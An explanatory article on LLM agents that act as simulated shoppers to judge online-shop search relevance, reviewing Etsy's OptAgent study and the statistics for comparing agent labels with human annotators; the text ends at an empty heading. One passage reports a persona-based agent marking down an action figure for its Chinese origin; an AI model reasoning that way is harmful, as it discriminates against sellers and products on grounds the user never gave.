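# How reliable are AI agents that stand in for shoppers when online shops are evaluated?

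## What is a simulated shopper, and what is it asked to judge?

A simulated shopper is a program, built on a large language model, that acts as a customer of an online shop. Its judgements or choices stand in for a person's in an evaluation. Shops and researchers use simulated shoppers to check search results, compare page designs and try out shopping assistants. For example, the e-commerce platform Shopify offers its merchants an app called *SimGym* as a research preview. The app sends AI shoppers into a merchant's store, where they browse, put items in the cart and comment on the experience.

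A shop that changes its search engine needs to know whether the new results suit its customers. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, faced this question in 2025. According to the company's engineering blog, *Code as Craft* (2026), a search for "fall decor" used to bring up loosely related things such as clothing, and the revised engine favours seasonal decorations. One query is weak evidence, and nobody can read the results of millions, so Etsy samples searches every day and has a language model label each result as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. The share of listings labelled fully relevant rose from 58% to 62% between August and October 2025. How much that rise means depends on whether people would have given the same labels.

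### How the agents work

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *PRECISE* (2026) prints a prompt that Amazon uses in production. It tells the model to act as an expert product judge, supplies the customer's query, and asks for some reasoning, a verdict of relevant or irrelevant, and an estimate of confidence. The prompt's wording also determines what counts as relevant. A product that meets only some of the criteria in the query is relevant, but a merely complementary product, such as a case for someone who searched for a phone, is irrelevant.

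Before each token, the model computes a score *z* for every candidate, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. The sampling temperature, *T*, controls the draw by making each candidate's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose the answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 the model would pick "relevant" four times as often as "irrelevant". At temperature 0.5 the ratio becomes sixteen to one, and at 0 the software always picks the candidate with the highest score. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore give different answers when the temperature is above 0. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, kept the temperature at 0.2 because they wanted consistent behaviour. Handa, Blincoe and colleagues (2025), in *OPTAGENT*, a study at Etsy, wanted variety and gave five agents temperatures spaced evenly between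 0 and 1.

The more common way to get variety is a persona, a written description of the customer the agent plays. A sample from Sun and colleagues describes a 34-year-old professional who prefers eco-friendly products under $400, is shopping for a home-office monitor, and cares about display quality and customer reviews. They based their personas on surveys of real participants. In *SimGym*, the research paper on Shopify's system, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) derived theirs from each shop's traffic records, scoring buyers on traits such as price sensitivity, how widely they look around, and interest in ethical sourcing. Handa and colleagues left personas out and varied the temperature instead, because they found that even a harmless-looking personality trait could lead an agent into discriminatory behaviour.

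A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and lets it act. At each step, the software gives the model a description of the current page and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns an action, a browser carries it out, and the loop repeats. Sun and colleagues' agents could take six actions: click, type, type and submit, clear, go back, and stop.

What the agent gets of a page is its observation format, and there are four common ones, which designers also mix:

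- Selected fields. The software extracts certain items from a listing and passes on nothing else. In the Etsy study these were the title, description, image, price, overall rating, first four reviews and shipping details.
- Page code. This is the HTML from which a browser builds the page. It is long and cluttered, so Sun and colleagues stripped out the styling and scripts and kept meaningful elements such as product titles and buttons.
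- Accessibility tree. This is a text outline of the page's headings, buttons and links, of the kind that screen readers use. Li and colleagues gave every element in it a reference number, so that the model could name exactly what it wanted to click.
- Screenshot. This is a picture of the page as a shopper would see it, with its layout, colours and photographs.

An agent can judge only from the information it is given. Allegro's *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a nearly minimal input. At Allegro, a marketplace that operates in Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian, the model receives the customer's query and the product's name. Its engineers tried adding the department and category but saw no improvement, so they removed them. They expect photographs to help with searches like "boho dress", where relevance depends largely on how the product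 looks.

Allegro's model doesn't browse. It labels a text record, making one judgement on evidence that somebody else has picked and that is the same every time. A browsing agent has to find its own evidence by deciding which results to open and when to stop, so a wrong answer may come from poor judgement or from never having reached the right page. It also needs a memory. When Li and colleagues removed it, 70.7% of the agents that diverged got stuck in navigation loops and never evaluated products. The Etsy agents fall between these two designs, since they submit a query to the live search page but then judge products on extracted fields.

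Two early browsing systems come up repeatedly in later papers. *UXAgent* (2025) generates thousands of personas and has them browse a real website in Chrome as a rehearsal for a usability test. *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,000 persona agents on Amazon.com to compare two versions of its filter panel.

### Four jobs and their human references

Simulated shoppers do four different jobs. They label how relevant a product is to a query, choose what to buy, rate an experience in a survey, and predict how a design change will affect real purchases. Each job has its own human data for comparison, and an agent that is good at one job may be poor at another.

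The reference for a relevance label is the label of a human annotator whom the shop pays or recruits. At Etsy, two employees label each pair of query and listing, and a review breaks ties. Allegro used two annotators working blind and an expert to settle their disagreements, and with about 30 experts it collected more than 380,000 labels. A label is correct if it follows the shop's guideline. Allegro, for example, instructs its model to treat a compatible third-party phone case as an exact match but third-party printer toner as only "highly substitutable". Guidelines also differ between shops, so a listing that fits half the query is partially relevant at Etsy but relevant under Amazon's prompt. The right answer can also change over time. Etsy notes that before 2020 people who searched for "face masks" mostly wanted costume or fashion items. The annotator did not type the query and isn't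 going to buy anything, so the label is an informed guess about what someone else wanted.

When an agent's job is to choose a product, the natural comparison is with what an actual shopper picked. Sun and colleagues had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant, for things like a monitor under $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. They then gave each person's persona to an agent and set it the same tasks. The person and the agent chose the same product in only about 2% of the pairs. I would expect a low match rate even from good stand-ins, because two friends with identical tastes would probably choose different products most of the time from a catalogue as large as Amazon's, and the same person might well choose differently a week later.

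Researchers therefore also use looser references, such as whether the shopper bought anything or a recording of a shopping session. The OPeRA dataset, for example, contains recorded sessions from 52 Amazon shoppers and the reasons they gave as they shopped. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) uses this dataset for training and testing.

*CustomerSim* (2026) uses no real shoppers. Its 360 personas have explicit preferences and dealbreakers, which map onto the acceptable products in a catalogue of 468, so software can check whether the agent's decision respects them. This makes scoring straightforward, but a perfect score shows only that the agent can follow a specification, and real customers break their own rules. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) uses a stricter test based on recorded behaviour. It gives models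 a user's history and asks whether that user put a certain product in the cart. In one example the user did not, but most models predicted the opposite, which the paper interprets as a sign that models overestimate people's intent to buy.

An agent's survey ratings are checked against the shopper's own. In the study by Sun and colleagues, participants rated statements about Rufus from 1 to 5 after each task, for instance that it was easy to interact with or that using it was mentally demanding, and the agents answered the same survey. Nobody can overrule a shopper who reports low trust in the assistant, so the agent's rating is useful only as a prediction of what the shopper would have ticked, whatever reasons the agent gives.

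Checking whether agents can predict the effect of a design change requires data from real visitors. In an A/B test, a shop randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares what the two groups do. Li and colleagues gathered A/B tests from 50 shops that had changed their visual theme and ran 600 agents per shop. They checked whether the share of agents adding something to the cart moved in the same direction as the share of real visitors, and by a similar amount. The agents are judged as a group, on the difference between the two versions. If the share rose from 9% to 10% among real visitors and from 40% to 44% among agents, the agents would have got the direction right despite adding to the cart far too often. The share for a single version is not very informative because it depends partly on the prompt, and these agents had instructions to hold off buying by default.

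The references can also contradict one another. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026), on search in an app store, separates textual relevance, which experts judge, from behavioural relevance, the likelihood that a user clicks or downloads. At Etsy, engagement often falls in experiments that improve relevance. A new search engine could therefore get better relevance labels but fewer clicks, even if both are measured accurately. An agent tested only on whether its labels match the annotators' would give no warning of that fall in clicks.

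### Why shops want a substitute for people

Human labels are slow and expensive. Sachdev, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search*, report that human labelling of 1,000 query-product pairs at Walmart took two to three weeks, including about a week for outside labellers to learn the task. The best-performing language model set-up took a little over three hours. Faster labelling can also help a company detect smaller changes in search relevance. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, used human labels to train a model that can label 150,000 rows in half an hour. This let Pinterest draw larger samples and balance them by topic and popularity. The smallest change in relevance that its experiments could reliably detect fell from between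 1.3% and 1.5% to 0.25% or less. Most of the gain came from the balancing, which had been impractical when people did the labelling.

A/B tests are limited instead by the supply of visitors. The six practitioners whom Lu and colleagues interviewed said it takes from three months to over a year to get from idea to decision, because teams compete for traffic and tests of similar page components have to be queued. Six people from one industry are a small sample, but Li and colleagues also report that a test often needs weeks of data and exposes paying customers to a design that may be worse. Their simulation of one shop took about five minutes.

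Shops can collect clicks and purchases at no extra cost, but people click for reasons other than relevance. Sachdev and colleagues give the example of "fresh lime", which gets a relatively high number of clicks from people who searched for "lemon". Popular listings collect clicks because they are popular, and new products have had no chance to collect any. The problem is worse for rare queries. Pinterest has a separate category for queries with fewer than ten searches, which is too few for useful click statistics. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) finds model labels especially promising for queries of middle and low frequency, but notes that clicks carry information about users that the labels may not replace.

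Rare queries also make some kinds of checking hard, because there is almost no traffic with which to test an agent's prediction of what customers will buy after such a query. A shop can still pay annotators to label these queries, and Wang and colleagues compared their model with human labels separately for the rarest group.

The builders of these systems mostly see them as only a partial substitute for people. Both *UXAgent* and *AGENT A/B* present their agents as a way to rehearse a study before running it with real people. Wang and colleagues found little bias in their model's labels, but they still use human labels for experiments that change the relevance ranking model. A shop with a new search engine is in a similar position.

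## How does such an agent score a product, and how was it checked against people?

Handa and colleagues, of Etsy and Arizona State University, built their simulated shoppers to help rewrite search queries. A vague or awkward query can bring up worse products than a different wording would. Their system, OptAgent, proposes several wordings, has simulated shoppers go through the results of each, and keeps the wordings that score well. Clicks are scarce for rare queries, so OptAgent relies entirely on the simulated shoppers to judge the wordings.

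The researchers ran OptAgent on 1,000 real queries in five groups: common queries, moderately common queries, rare queries, queries about a particular fandom, and queries in several languages, including German, French and Italian.

### From a search page to a set of labels

An agent starts by submitting a query to Etsy's search and taking the first page of results. It drops the sponsored listings, which appear there partly because the seller paid, and keeps the remaining 60 or so products. For each one, the software extracts the fields listed earlier, from the title and price to the first four reviews. The model never clicks on anything in the listing.

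The model then labels the products one at a time. It is prompted to act as a product analyst for Etsy, not as a customer. For each product, it must write a summary of the good and bad points, then choose one of three labels: highly relevant, somewhat relevant or not relevant. The software converts these labels to 1, 0 and −1.

The prompt explains the labels mainly through three examples:

- For "healthy energy drink", a healthy snack is not relevant, even though it costs a dollar, comes from a highly rated seller and would arrive the next day.
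- For "House of Staunton Chess Set", a good wooden chess set from another maker is somewhat relevant.
- For "renaissance-style necklace", a necklace in the right style is highly relevant, even though it would take ten days to arrive.

In these examples the label depends on how well the product matches the query, and a late delivery does not lower it. The instructions make this a little less clear, because the model is also told to consider value for money, the seller's reputation, customer reviews and delivery times in its analysis. The model writes the summary before the label, so any complaint in the summary is part of its input when it produces the label.

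Five agents go through this process. They all run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with the same prompt and fields, and differ only in temperature (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). A product's relevance is the average of the five labels. If three agents choose 1 and two choose 0, the product gets 0.6.

Averaging smooths out some of the randomness in single answers, but it also hides disagreement. A product that all five agents label 0 gets the same average as one that two agents label 1, two label −1 and one labels 0. That difference may be worth keeping, since Etsy's engineers, who also run a model repeatedly to label search results, found that its labels match human ones better when its answers agree with each other. They think these may be the easier cases. More runs do not help with missing information, such as a colour that is absent from the fields all five agents read.

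Handa and colleagues give one example of the discriminatory behaviour that led them to drop personas. They used a persona from *UXAgent* named Michael, a 41-year-old software engineer and start-up founder who likes durable goods and looks for ethical brands. His query returned an action figure that matched it directly, with a low price and fast, free shipping. The agent counted the toy's Chinese origin against it, reasoning that Michael cares about quality and ethical sourcing, though nothing in the persona mentions China. This is a single case, and they don't estimate how often such reasoning occurs.

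### Choosing what to buy

After labelling the page, each agent makes one purchase decision. The model receives the query and a list of the products, each with its price and a short summary. Its instructions are to act like a real customer and buy a reasonable number of items, though it may also buy nothing. The purchase is simulated, and the system uses only the amount the agent would have spent.

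The purchase step relies on the summaries, so mistakes from the labelling step can carry over. If an agent has wrongly written that a tumbler does not come in green, it is unlikely to buy that tumbler for someone who asked for green.

The agents were much more likely to buy products near the top of the page than products near the bottom. Handa and colleagues treat this as evidence that the agents behave like real shoppers, because earlier research found the same habit in people. This evidence is fairly weak, since they did not compare the agents' choices with what Etsy customers bought after the same searches. The pattern could also arise because search engines are designed to put the best matches first, so a careful buyer would choose from the top anyway, or because language models can favour items early in a list. Shuffling the list before the purchase decision would help to separate these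 explanations.

### From labels to one score

OptAgent combines the labels and the purchases into a single score for the query:

F = 0.5 × s₁₀ + 0.4 × sₐ + 0.1 × n

Here s₁₀ is the average relevance of the first ten products, sₐ is the average relevance of all the products on the page, and n is the purchase value, squeezed into a range from 0 to 1:

n = 1 − exp(−0.02 × spend in dollars)

If the first ten products average 0.6, the whole page averages 0.5, and the agent spends $40, then n = 1 − exp(−0.8) = 0.551 and F = 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.055 = 0.555.

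The first ten products affect this score the most because they count in both averages. On a page of 60 products, raising one of them from partially to fully relevant adds 0.05 through s₁₀ and about 0.007 through sₐ, or about 0.057 in total. The same improvement to a product further down adds only about 0.007.

The exponential limits how much a large purchase can raise the score. Spending $10 gives n = 0.18, $100 gives 0.86 and $200 gives 0.98, so the second hundred dollars adds only about 0.012 to F. Price still matters at the lower end. If one shopper wants a $10 sticker and another a $100 necklace, and each finds exactly the right thing, the necklace search scores 0.068 higher on the purchase term alone. That is slightly more than the gain from making a top-ten product fully instead of partially relevant. A wording that brings up more expensive products can therefore score slightly higher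 without being any better for the customer.

In practice, the purchase term contributed little to the gain in F. In the first round of rewriting, 97.26% of the gain came from relevance. By the last round, the purchase term's share had risen to 5.87%.

### What a score costs

OptAgent uses a genetic algorithm to search for query wordings that score well. It starts with five wordings of a query, which the agents score. It keeps the top scorers and has the model fill the remaining places, either by combining two wordings into one (crossover) or by revising a wording based on feedback (mutation). The agents then score the new set, and the process runs for four rounds.

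Scoring one wording takes 305 model calls, because each of the five agents labels about 60 products and makes one purchase decision. Five wordings take 1,525 calls, and four rounds take 6,100. The rewriting adds nine more, for a total of 6,109. Handa and colleagues put the cost at $8 per optimised query, or about $8,000 for all 1,000. They estimated this from the length of the prompts, typical page content and Google's prices at the time, which were $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

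Nearly all of the money is spent on judging products. Scoring one page of results costs about 40 cents, calculated by dividing the total by the number of calls. A shop that only wanted to evaluate its existing search engine could have five agents judge the results of 1,000 queries for roughly $400.

OptAgent reports an average gain of 22% in F over the customers' original queries. Because F is based on the agents' scores, the meaning of this gain depends on how well those scores reflect human judgement.

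### The check against people

To test this, the researchers drew a random sample of 287 items, stratified to cover the different rewriting methods and query groups. They recruited graduate students and e-commerce experts, who each saw a query and a product the agent had retrieved, and judged how relevant the product was. These annotators could also visit the product's Etsy page, read the full listing and open its menus, while the agents had to work from the extracted fields.

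The annotators rated products on a three-point scale. A fully relevant product matches the query and the intent behind it. A partially relevant product matches some of the query but is too broad, too narrow or slightly off-topic. A product is irrelevant if seeing it among the top results would make the annotator think the search function was broken. Etsy gives its own staff almost the same test for irrelevance in its regular work.

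Two people labelled each item independently and chose the same label for 64.1% of the 287 items, or about 184. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They used the quadratic version, which penalises a disagreement between "fully relevant" and "irrelevant" four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement. The result was 0.539, which they describe as moderate agreement.

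The OptAgent study then converted the labels to 1, 0 and −1 and took the average of the two annotators as the human score. Averaging is a simple way to handle disagreement, but it loses some information. If one person labels a product fully relevant and the other irrelevant, the average is 0, the same as if both had labelled it partially relevant. Allegro and Etsy have someone settle the disagreements in their own labelling, which produces a definite answer for each item and gives the people involved a chance to notice that one annotator has missed something on the page. The OptAgent annotators disagreed on about 103 items, and each of those disagreements went into the human score unresolved.

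The researchers compared the agents' scores with the human scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.552 between the agents' scores and the average of the two people's scores, and 0.532 between the two people's scores.

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
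| One person with another | Same label | 64.1% |
| One person with another | Quadratic kappa | 0.539 |
| One person with another | Pearson correlation | 0.532 |
| Agents with the average of two people | Pearson correlation | 0.552 |

In the last two rows, the agents had an easier comparison than the people did, because an average of two people is less erratic than one person's labels. The agents' slightly higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they agree with people better than people agree with each other. The researchers give the share of identical labels and the kappa only for people, so we can't compare the agents with the annotators on those measures.

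### What the paper leaves unclear

The paper's main text describes the sample as 287 queries, but its appendix describes it as 287 pairs of a query and a product. Pairs seem more likely, since the annotators judged one product at a time, but the appendix also mentions a human score "for each query".

The main text and the appendix also differ on which of the agents' scores the researchers correlated with the human ones. According to the appendix, it was F. F would be an odd choice if the sample consisted of pairs, because it describes a whole page of about 60 products plus a purchase decision, while the human score describes a single product. If a search returned 59 excellent products and one bad one, and the bad one landed in the sample, the annotators would give it a low score but F would still be high, even if the agents had labelled every product correctly.

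The natural alternative is to compare the average of the agents' five labels for a product with the annotators' labels for the same product. A correlation of 0.552 would then directly measure how well the agents judge individual products. If the researchers used F instead, it would mean only that pages the agents score higher tend to contain products that people find more relevant. Anyone who wants to use such agents as annotators needs the product-level figure.

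The appendix also omits some smaller details, such as how many annotators there were, how many of them were experts, and which languages they read, although one of the query groups in the sample was multilingual. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, so if more than two people shared the work, the researchers must have decided whose label counted as the first and whose as the second for each item. They do not explain how, though the choice probably makes little difference to the result.

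The agents also probably saw somewhat more than the list of extracted fields suggests, which makes the study harder to repeat exactly. The list does not include the seller, but the model was instructed in the prompt to consider seller information, and in one printed example the agent comments on the seller's name.

A later version of the paper might have cleared up these points, but *Divij Handa*, the first author's page on the computer science publication database CSAuthors, lists OptAgent only once, as a preprint from October 2025.

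### Two failures found by reading cases

Handa and colleagues also read examples of the agents' reasoning. They found it reasonable in most cases but identified two kinds of failure and print one example of each.

In the first example, the query was "bridesmaid green wine tumbler". The product came in green, but only the dropdown menu showed this, so the agent concluded that the colour was unavailable. The second query was "freida mcfadden", the name of an author. The agent recognised that the product matched the name but hesitated because the product had no customer reviews and the seller's name did not inspire confidence. The researchers considered both products fully relevant, but the agent labelled them partially relevant.

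The examples show that these failures happen, but not how often. The researchers do not report how many cases they read, how many contained either failure, or how many of the disagreements in the sample of 287 the two failures explain. They expect missed menu information to matter most when a query specifies a quality such as colour or size, and reliance on reviews to matter most for new products. Both expectations are plausible, but the researchers give no counts to support them.

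The paper prints only one agent's reasoning for each example, so it is also unclear whether the other four made the same mistake. If one agent out of five marks a top-ten product down from fully to partially relevant, F falls by about 0.011. If all five do, it falls by 0.057. All five agents shared the input that lacked the tumbler's colour, so the larger drop seems more likely there. The author-name case is less clear, because the agent had the information it needed but misjudged how much the missing reviews mattered.

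## What do the agreement measures show, and what do they miss?

In both of the failures printed in the Etsy study, the agent labelled a fully relevant product as only partially relevant. Agreement measures summarise how well an agent's labels match people's, but several of them can look good even when the agent makes this mistake on half of the fully relevant products, as the following invented example shows.

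Suppose people label 100 products: 50 fully relevant, 30 partially relevant and 20 irrelevant. An agent gives the same labels, except that it marks 25 of the 50 fully relevant products as partially relevant. A confusion table sets the two sets of labels against each other:

| People's label | Agent: full | Agent: partial | Agent: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
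| Partial | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 55 | 20 | 100 |

The problem is obvious from the top row. It is much harder to see once the table has become a single number.

### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

Exact match is the share of items that have the same label on both sides, here (25 + 30 + 20) / 100 = 75%. It is easy to understand and works well when the labels have no natural order and are about equally common. In search results, though, one label is often much more common than the others. If 95 out of 100 results are relevant, an agent that labels everything relevant has an exact match of 95%, even though it can't tell a good result from a bad one.

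Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of products that people give that label multiplied by the share that the agent gives it. In the example, this is 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.33, so κ = 0.42 / 0.67 = 0.63. The agent that labels everything relevant gets a κ of 0.

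Percent agreement and kappa can also differ widely in real data. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three evaluating models with one another. In one category, the models agreed on a high percentage of items, but kappa was low because the labels were so unbalanced.

Kappa suits two raters and unordered labels. It weights all disagreements equally, so calling a fully relevant product irrelevant counts the same as calling it partially relevant.

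### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Relevance labels do have an order, and quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account. Code the labels as 1, 0 and −1. Then:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

In the example, the agent's label differs from people's by one step for 25 products, so the observed value is 0.25. If the agent's labels were paired with people's labels at random, 52% of the pairs would differ by one step and 15% by two. A two-step difference counts four times as much as a one-step difference, so the chance value is 0.52 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.12. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25 / 1.12 = 0.78. This is higher than plain kappa because the agent never confuses a fully relevant product with an irrelevant one.

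Both kappas need two raters, while a shop may have thirty annotators who each label some of the products. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this, as well as missing labels. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, define it as:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two labels of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all labels, whoever gave them. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. In the example, alpha is 0.61 if every disagreement counts the same and 0.77 if each is weighted by the squared difference between the labels. These values are close to the two kappas, as expected with only two raters.

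### Why a correlation can miss a shift

When an agent's scores are averages of several runs, they can take values like 0.6, and it makes little sense to ask for an exact match with a label. Researchers then usually turn to the Pearson correlation:

r = covariance(x, y) / (SD(x) × SD(y))

SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely the scores are spread. In the example, r is 0.83, the highest figure so far.

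The covariance and the standard deviations depend only on how far each score is from its rater's average. If an agent lowers every score by the same amount, its average drops by that amount too, so the correlation stays the same. Multiplying all of the agent's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation either, because both the covariance and the agent's standard deviation are multiplied by that number and it cancels out.

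Pearson correlation can hide a very large error. Suppose people label 60 products fully relevant and 40 partially relevant, and the agent labels the same 60 partially relevant and the same 40 irrelevant. The agent reports that the shop has no fully relevant results and gets every label wrong, so the exact match is 0%. Weighted kappa is 0.32, but the Pearson correlation is 1.

Rank correlations have the same limitation, since they use only the order of the scores. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of items both sides put in the same order. For the first example they are 0.80 and 0.77 (with the usual adjustment for ties). Rank correlations work well if the shop only needs to know the order of its products from best to worst.

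In the first example, the agent lowers only some of the labels, so the shift is not uniform, but the correlation still does not reflect part of it. We can see this by comparing the agent, which I'll call strict, with an erratic one that also makes 25 mistakes, but in both directions. The erratic agent marks 12 fully relevant products as partially relevant and 13 partially relevant ones as fully relevant.

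| Measure | Strict agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 75% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Mean signed difference | −0.25 | +0.01 |
| Share labelled fully relevant (people: 50%) | 25% | 51% |

The strict agent scores higher than the erratic one on both plain kappa and the Pearson correlation. Both agents agree with people on 75% of labels, but the strict agent's kappa is higher because it uses the labels in different proportions from people, which lowers the agreement expected by chance from about 0.38 to 0.33. But a shop that wants to know what share of its results are fully relevant would get a much more accurate estimate from the erratic agent, whose mistakes largely cancel out. The strict agent reports half the true share however many products it labels.

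The mean signed difference, which is the average of the agent's score minus the person's, shows this. It is −0.25 for the strict agent, so its labels are on average a quarter of a step lower than the person's. It can't replace the other measures, because an agent that raised as many labels as it lowered would score 0 even if most of its labels were wrong. It also doesn't show which labels are affected. That requires the confusion table, which has only nine cells when there are three labels.

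A full confusion table can still hide a weakness that affects only some queries or products. If an agent matches people on 90% of ordinary queries but on 40% of those that specify a colour, and a tenth of all queries specify one, its overall match is still 85%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a model that checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators, but only 0.24 on concepts that had been altered. To find such weaknesses, a shop could draw up separate tables for queries that mention a colour or size, and for listings without reviews.

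Weighted kappa and the Pearson correlation are more closely related than they look. With the labels coded as numbers, weighted kappa equals:

2 × covariance(x, y) / (SD(x)² + SD(y)² + (difference between the averages)²)

The denominator of weighted kappa is at least 2 × SD(x) × SD(y), so when two raters agree better than chance, weighted kappa can't be higher than the Pearson correlation. The two measures are equal only if both raters' scores have the same mean and standard deviation.

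The Etsy study by Handa and colleagues reports a weighted kappa of 0.539 and a Pearson correlation of 0.532 between its two annotators. These figures can't both come from the same labels if the rating categories are equally spaced, as is usual. The researchers may have calculated them on slightly different data, or one may be an error. The gap is less than 0.01, so it makes little difference to what follows.

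### Agreement on the ranking of whole systems

A shop may not need a correct label for every product if all it wants to know is which of several search engines is best. In that case, researchers can score each engine once with people's labels and once with the agent's, and compare the two rankings. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

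In *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?*, Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025) ranked film recommender systems using a model's relevance labels and again using people's. The two rankings had a tau of 0.87. With ten systems, that would mean about three of the 45 pairs were in a different order in the two rankings.

A ranking can be correct even when the labels contain quite large errors. If the strict agent halves the share of fully relevant products for every engine, the best engine still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong when the error affects one engine more than another. Suppose engine A returns 50 fully relevant products, 5 of them new, and engine B returns 54, 15 of them new. An agent that rates every new product below fully relevant would count 45 for A and 39 for B, and would therefore rank the worse engine first.

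A high tau is also weak evidence that the agents can rank similar systems correctly. Tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, and a set that includes some very poor systems has many pairs that are easy to order. The three wrongly ordered pairs are probably among those with similar scores. A shop deciding whether to launch a slightly improved version of its search engine has to compare two systems that are this close.

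### Is 0.552 as good as a person?

The Etsy agents had a correlation of 0.552 with the average of two people, compared with 0.532 between the two people, but an average is easier to match than one person. Another person's correlation with that average would also be expected to exceed 0.532. That expected correlation is the human ceiling for this comparison, and it can be calculated in a few lines.

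Assume that all annotators are equally reliable, so that any two of them have the same correlation, ρ, and scale each one's labels to have a variance of 1. The average of two annotators then has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2ρ) / 4 = (1 + ρ) / 2. A third person's covariance with that average is ρ. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

ρ / √((1 + ρ) / 2) = ρ × √(2 / (1 + ρ)) = 0.532 × √(2 / 1.532) = 0.608

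A third person would be expected to correlate at about 0.61 with the two annotators' average, which is higher than the agents' 0.552. If the agents match both annotators equally well, their correlation with a single annotator is about 0.552 / 1.143 = 0.48, compared with 0.53 between the two annotators.

The comparison also slightly favors the agents because their scores are averaged over five runs, which makes them steadier, while a person labels each product only once. Averaging five labels from the same person, each made afresh, would probably make that person's score steadier too.

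An agent could score well above the human ceiling, because the individual person's labels that set the ceiling are noisy too. The reliability of an average of *m* annotators is *m*ρ / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two annotators. For the two annotators in the Etsy study, this is 0.69. An agent that always gave the consensus verdict of a very large group of such annotators could therefore reach a correlation of √0.69 = 0.83 with the pair's average label.

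The adjustment matters less on tasks where people agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses generated by language models, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The formula gives a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, matching the paper's figure. A tenth person's ratings would be expected to have a correlation of 0.98 with that average, barely higher than the 0.967 expected with a single rater. Averaging makes much more difference at Etsy because people there agreed far less.

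#### How certain the comparison is

The sample of 287 items also leaves a good deal of uncertainty: the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of r = 0.552 is about 0.47 to 0.63. This uses the standard Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3). Here z is 0.621, and its 95% interval of 0.621 ± 0.116 is converted back into correlations.

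The interval around 0.552 includes both 0.532 and the ceiling of 0.608. The agents may therefore match the average as well as another person would, or they may do clearly worse. The ceiling is also an estimate. The interval around 0.532 runs from about 0.44 to 0.61, which puts the ceiling between 0.52 and 0.68. Even if the ceiling were exactly 0.608, about 540 independent items would be needed to exclude it from the interval around 0.552.

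The true interval may be wider still. Fisher's formula assumes that the items are independent, but products retrieved for the same query tend to be similarly easy or hard. The Etsy sample covered several rewriting methods applied to the same 1,000 queries, so some items may well share a query. As an illustration, if there were four products per query and errors within a query had a correlation of 0.3, the 287 items would carry about as much information as 151 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.43 to 0.65.

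A better method is to randomly resample whole queries many times and recalculate both the agents' correlation and the human ceiling each time. This gives an interval for the difference between them, which is the quantity of interest. It can't be done from the published averages because it requires the individual labels.

#### Comparing like with like

*Retrieve, Annotate, Evaluate, Repeat* (Hosseini, Kober and colleagues, 2024) makes the same uneven comparison. It used a model to label 20,000 query-product pairs at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. For English queries, the model matched the human majority vote on 65.6% of pairs, while two people matched each other on 60.2%. The paper describes these figures as in line with each other. But the majority vote came from two annotators, plus a tiebreaker where they disagreed, so it is likely to be more stable than one person's label.

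Comparing the original annotators with the majority vote would cause the opposite problem, because their votes helped decide the majority. A fair test needs a person whose label was not counted in that vote.

A simpler solution is to compare the model with individual people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators checked 90 model responses, with two annotators per response. Kappa was 0.71 between the model and individual annotators, and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. These figures are directly comparable, and the model's agreement was slightly lower.

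Another option is to replace one member of a human panel with the model. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on automatically written literature surveys, did this and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.658 for the panel of human experts and 0.640 with the model in place of one of them. The drop is small, but kappa alone can't show whether it is small enough for the model to be an acceptable substitute.

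### A stricter rule for replacing people

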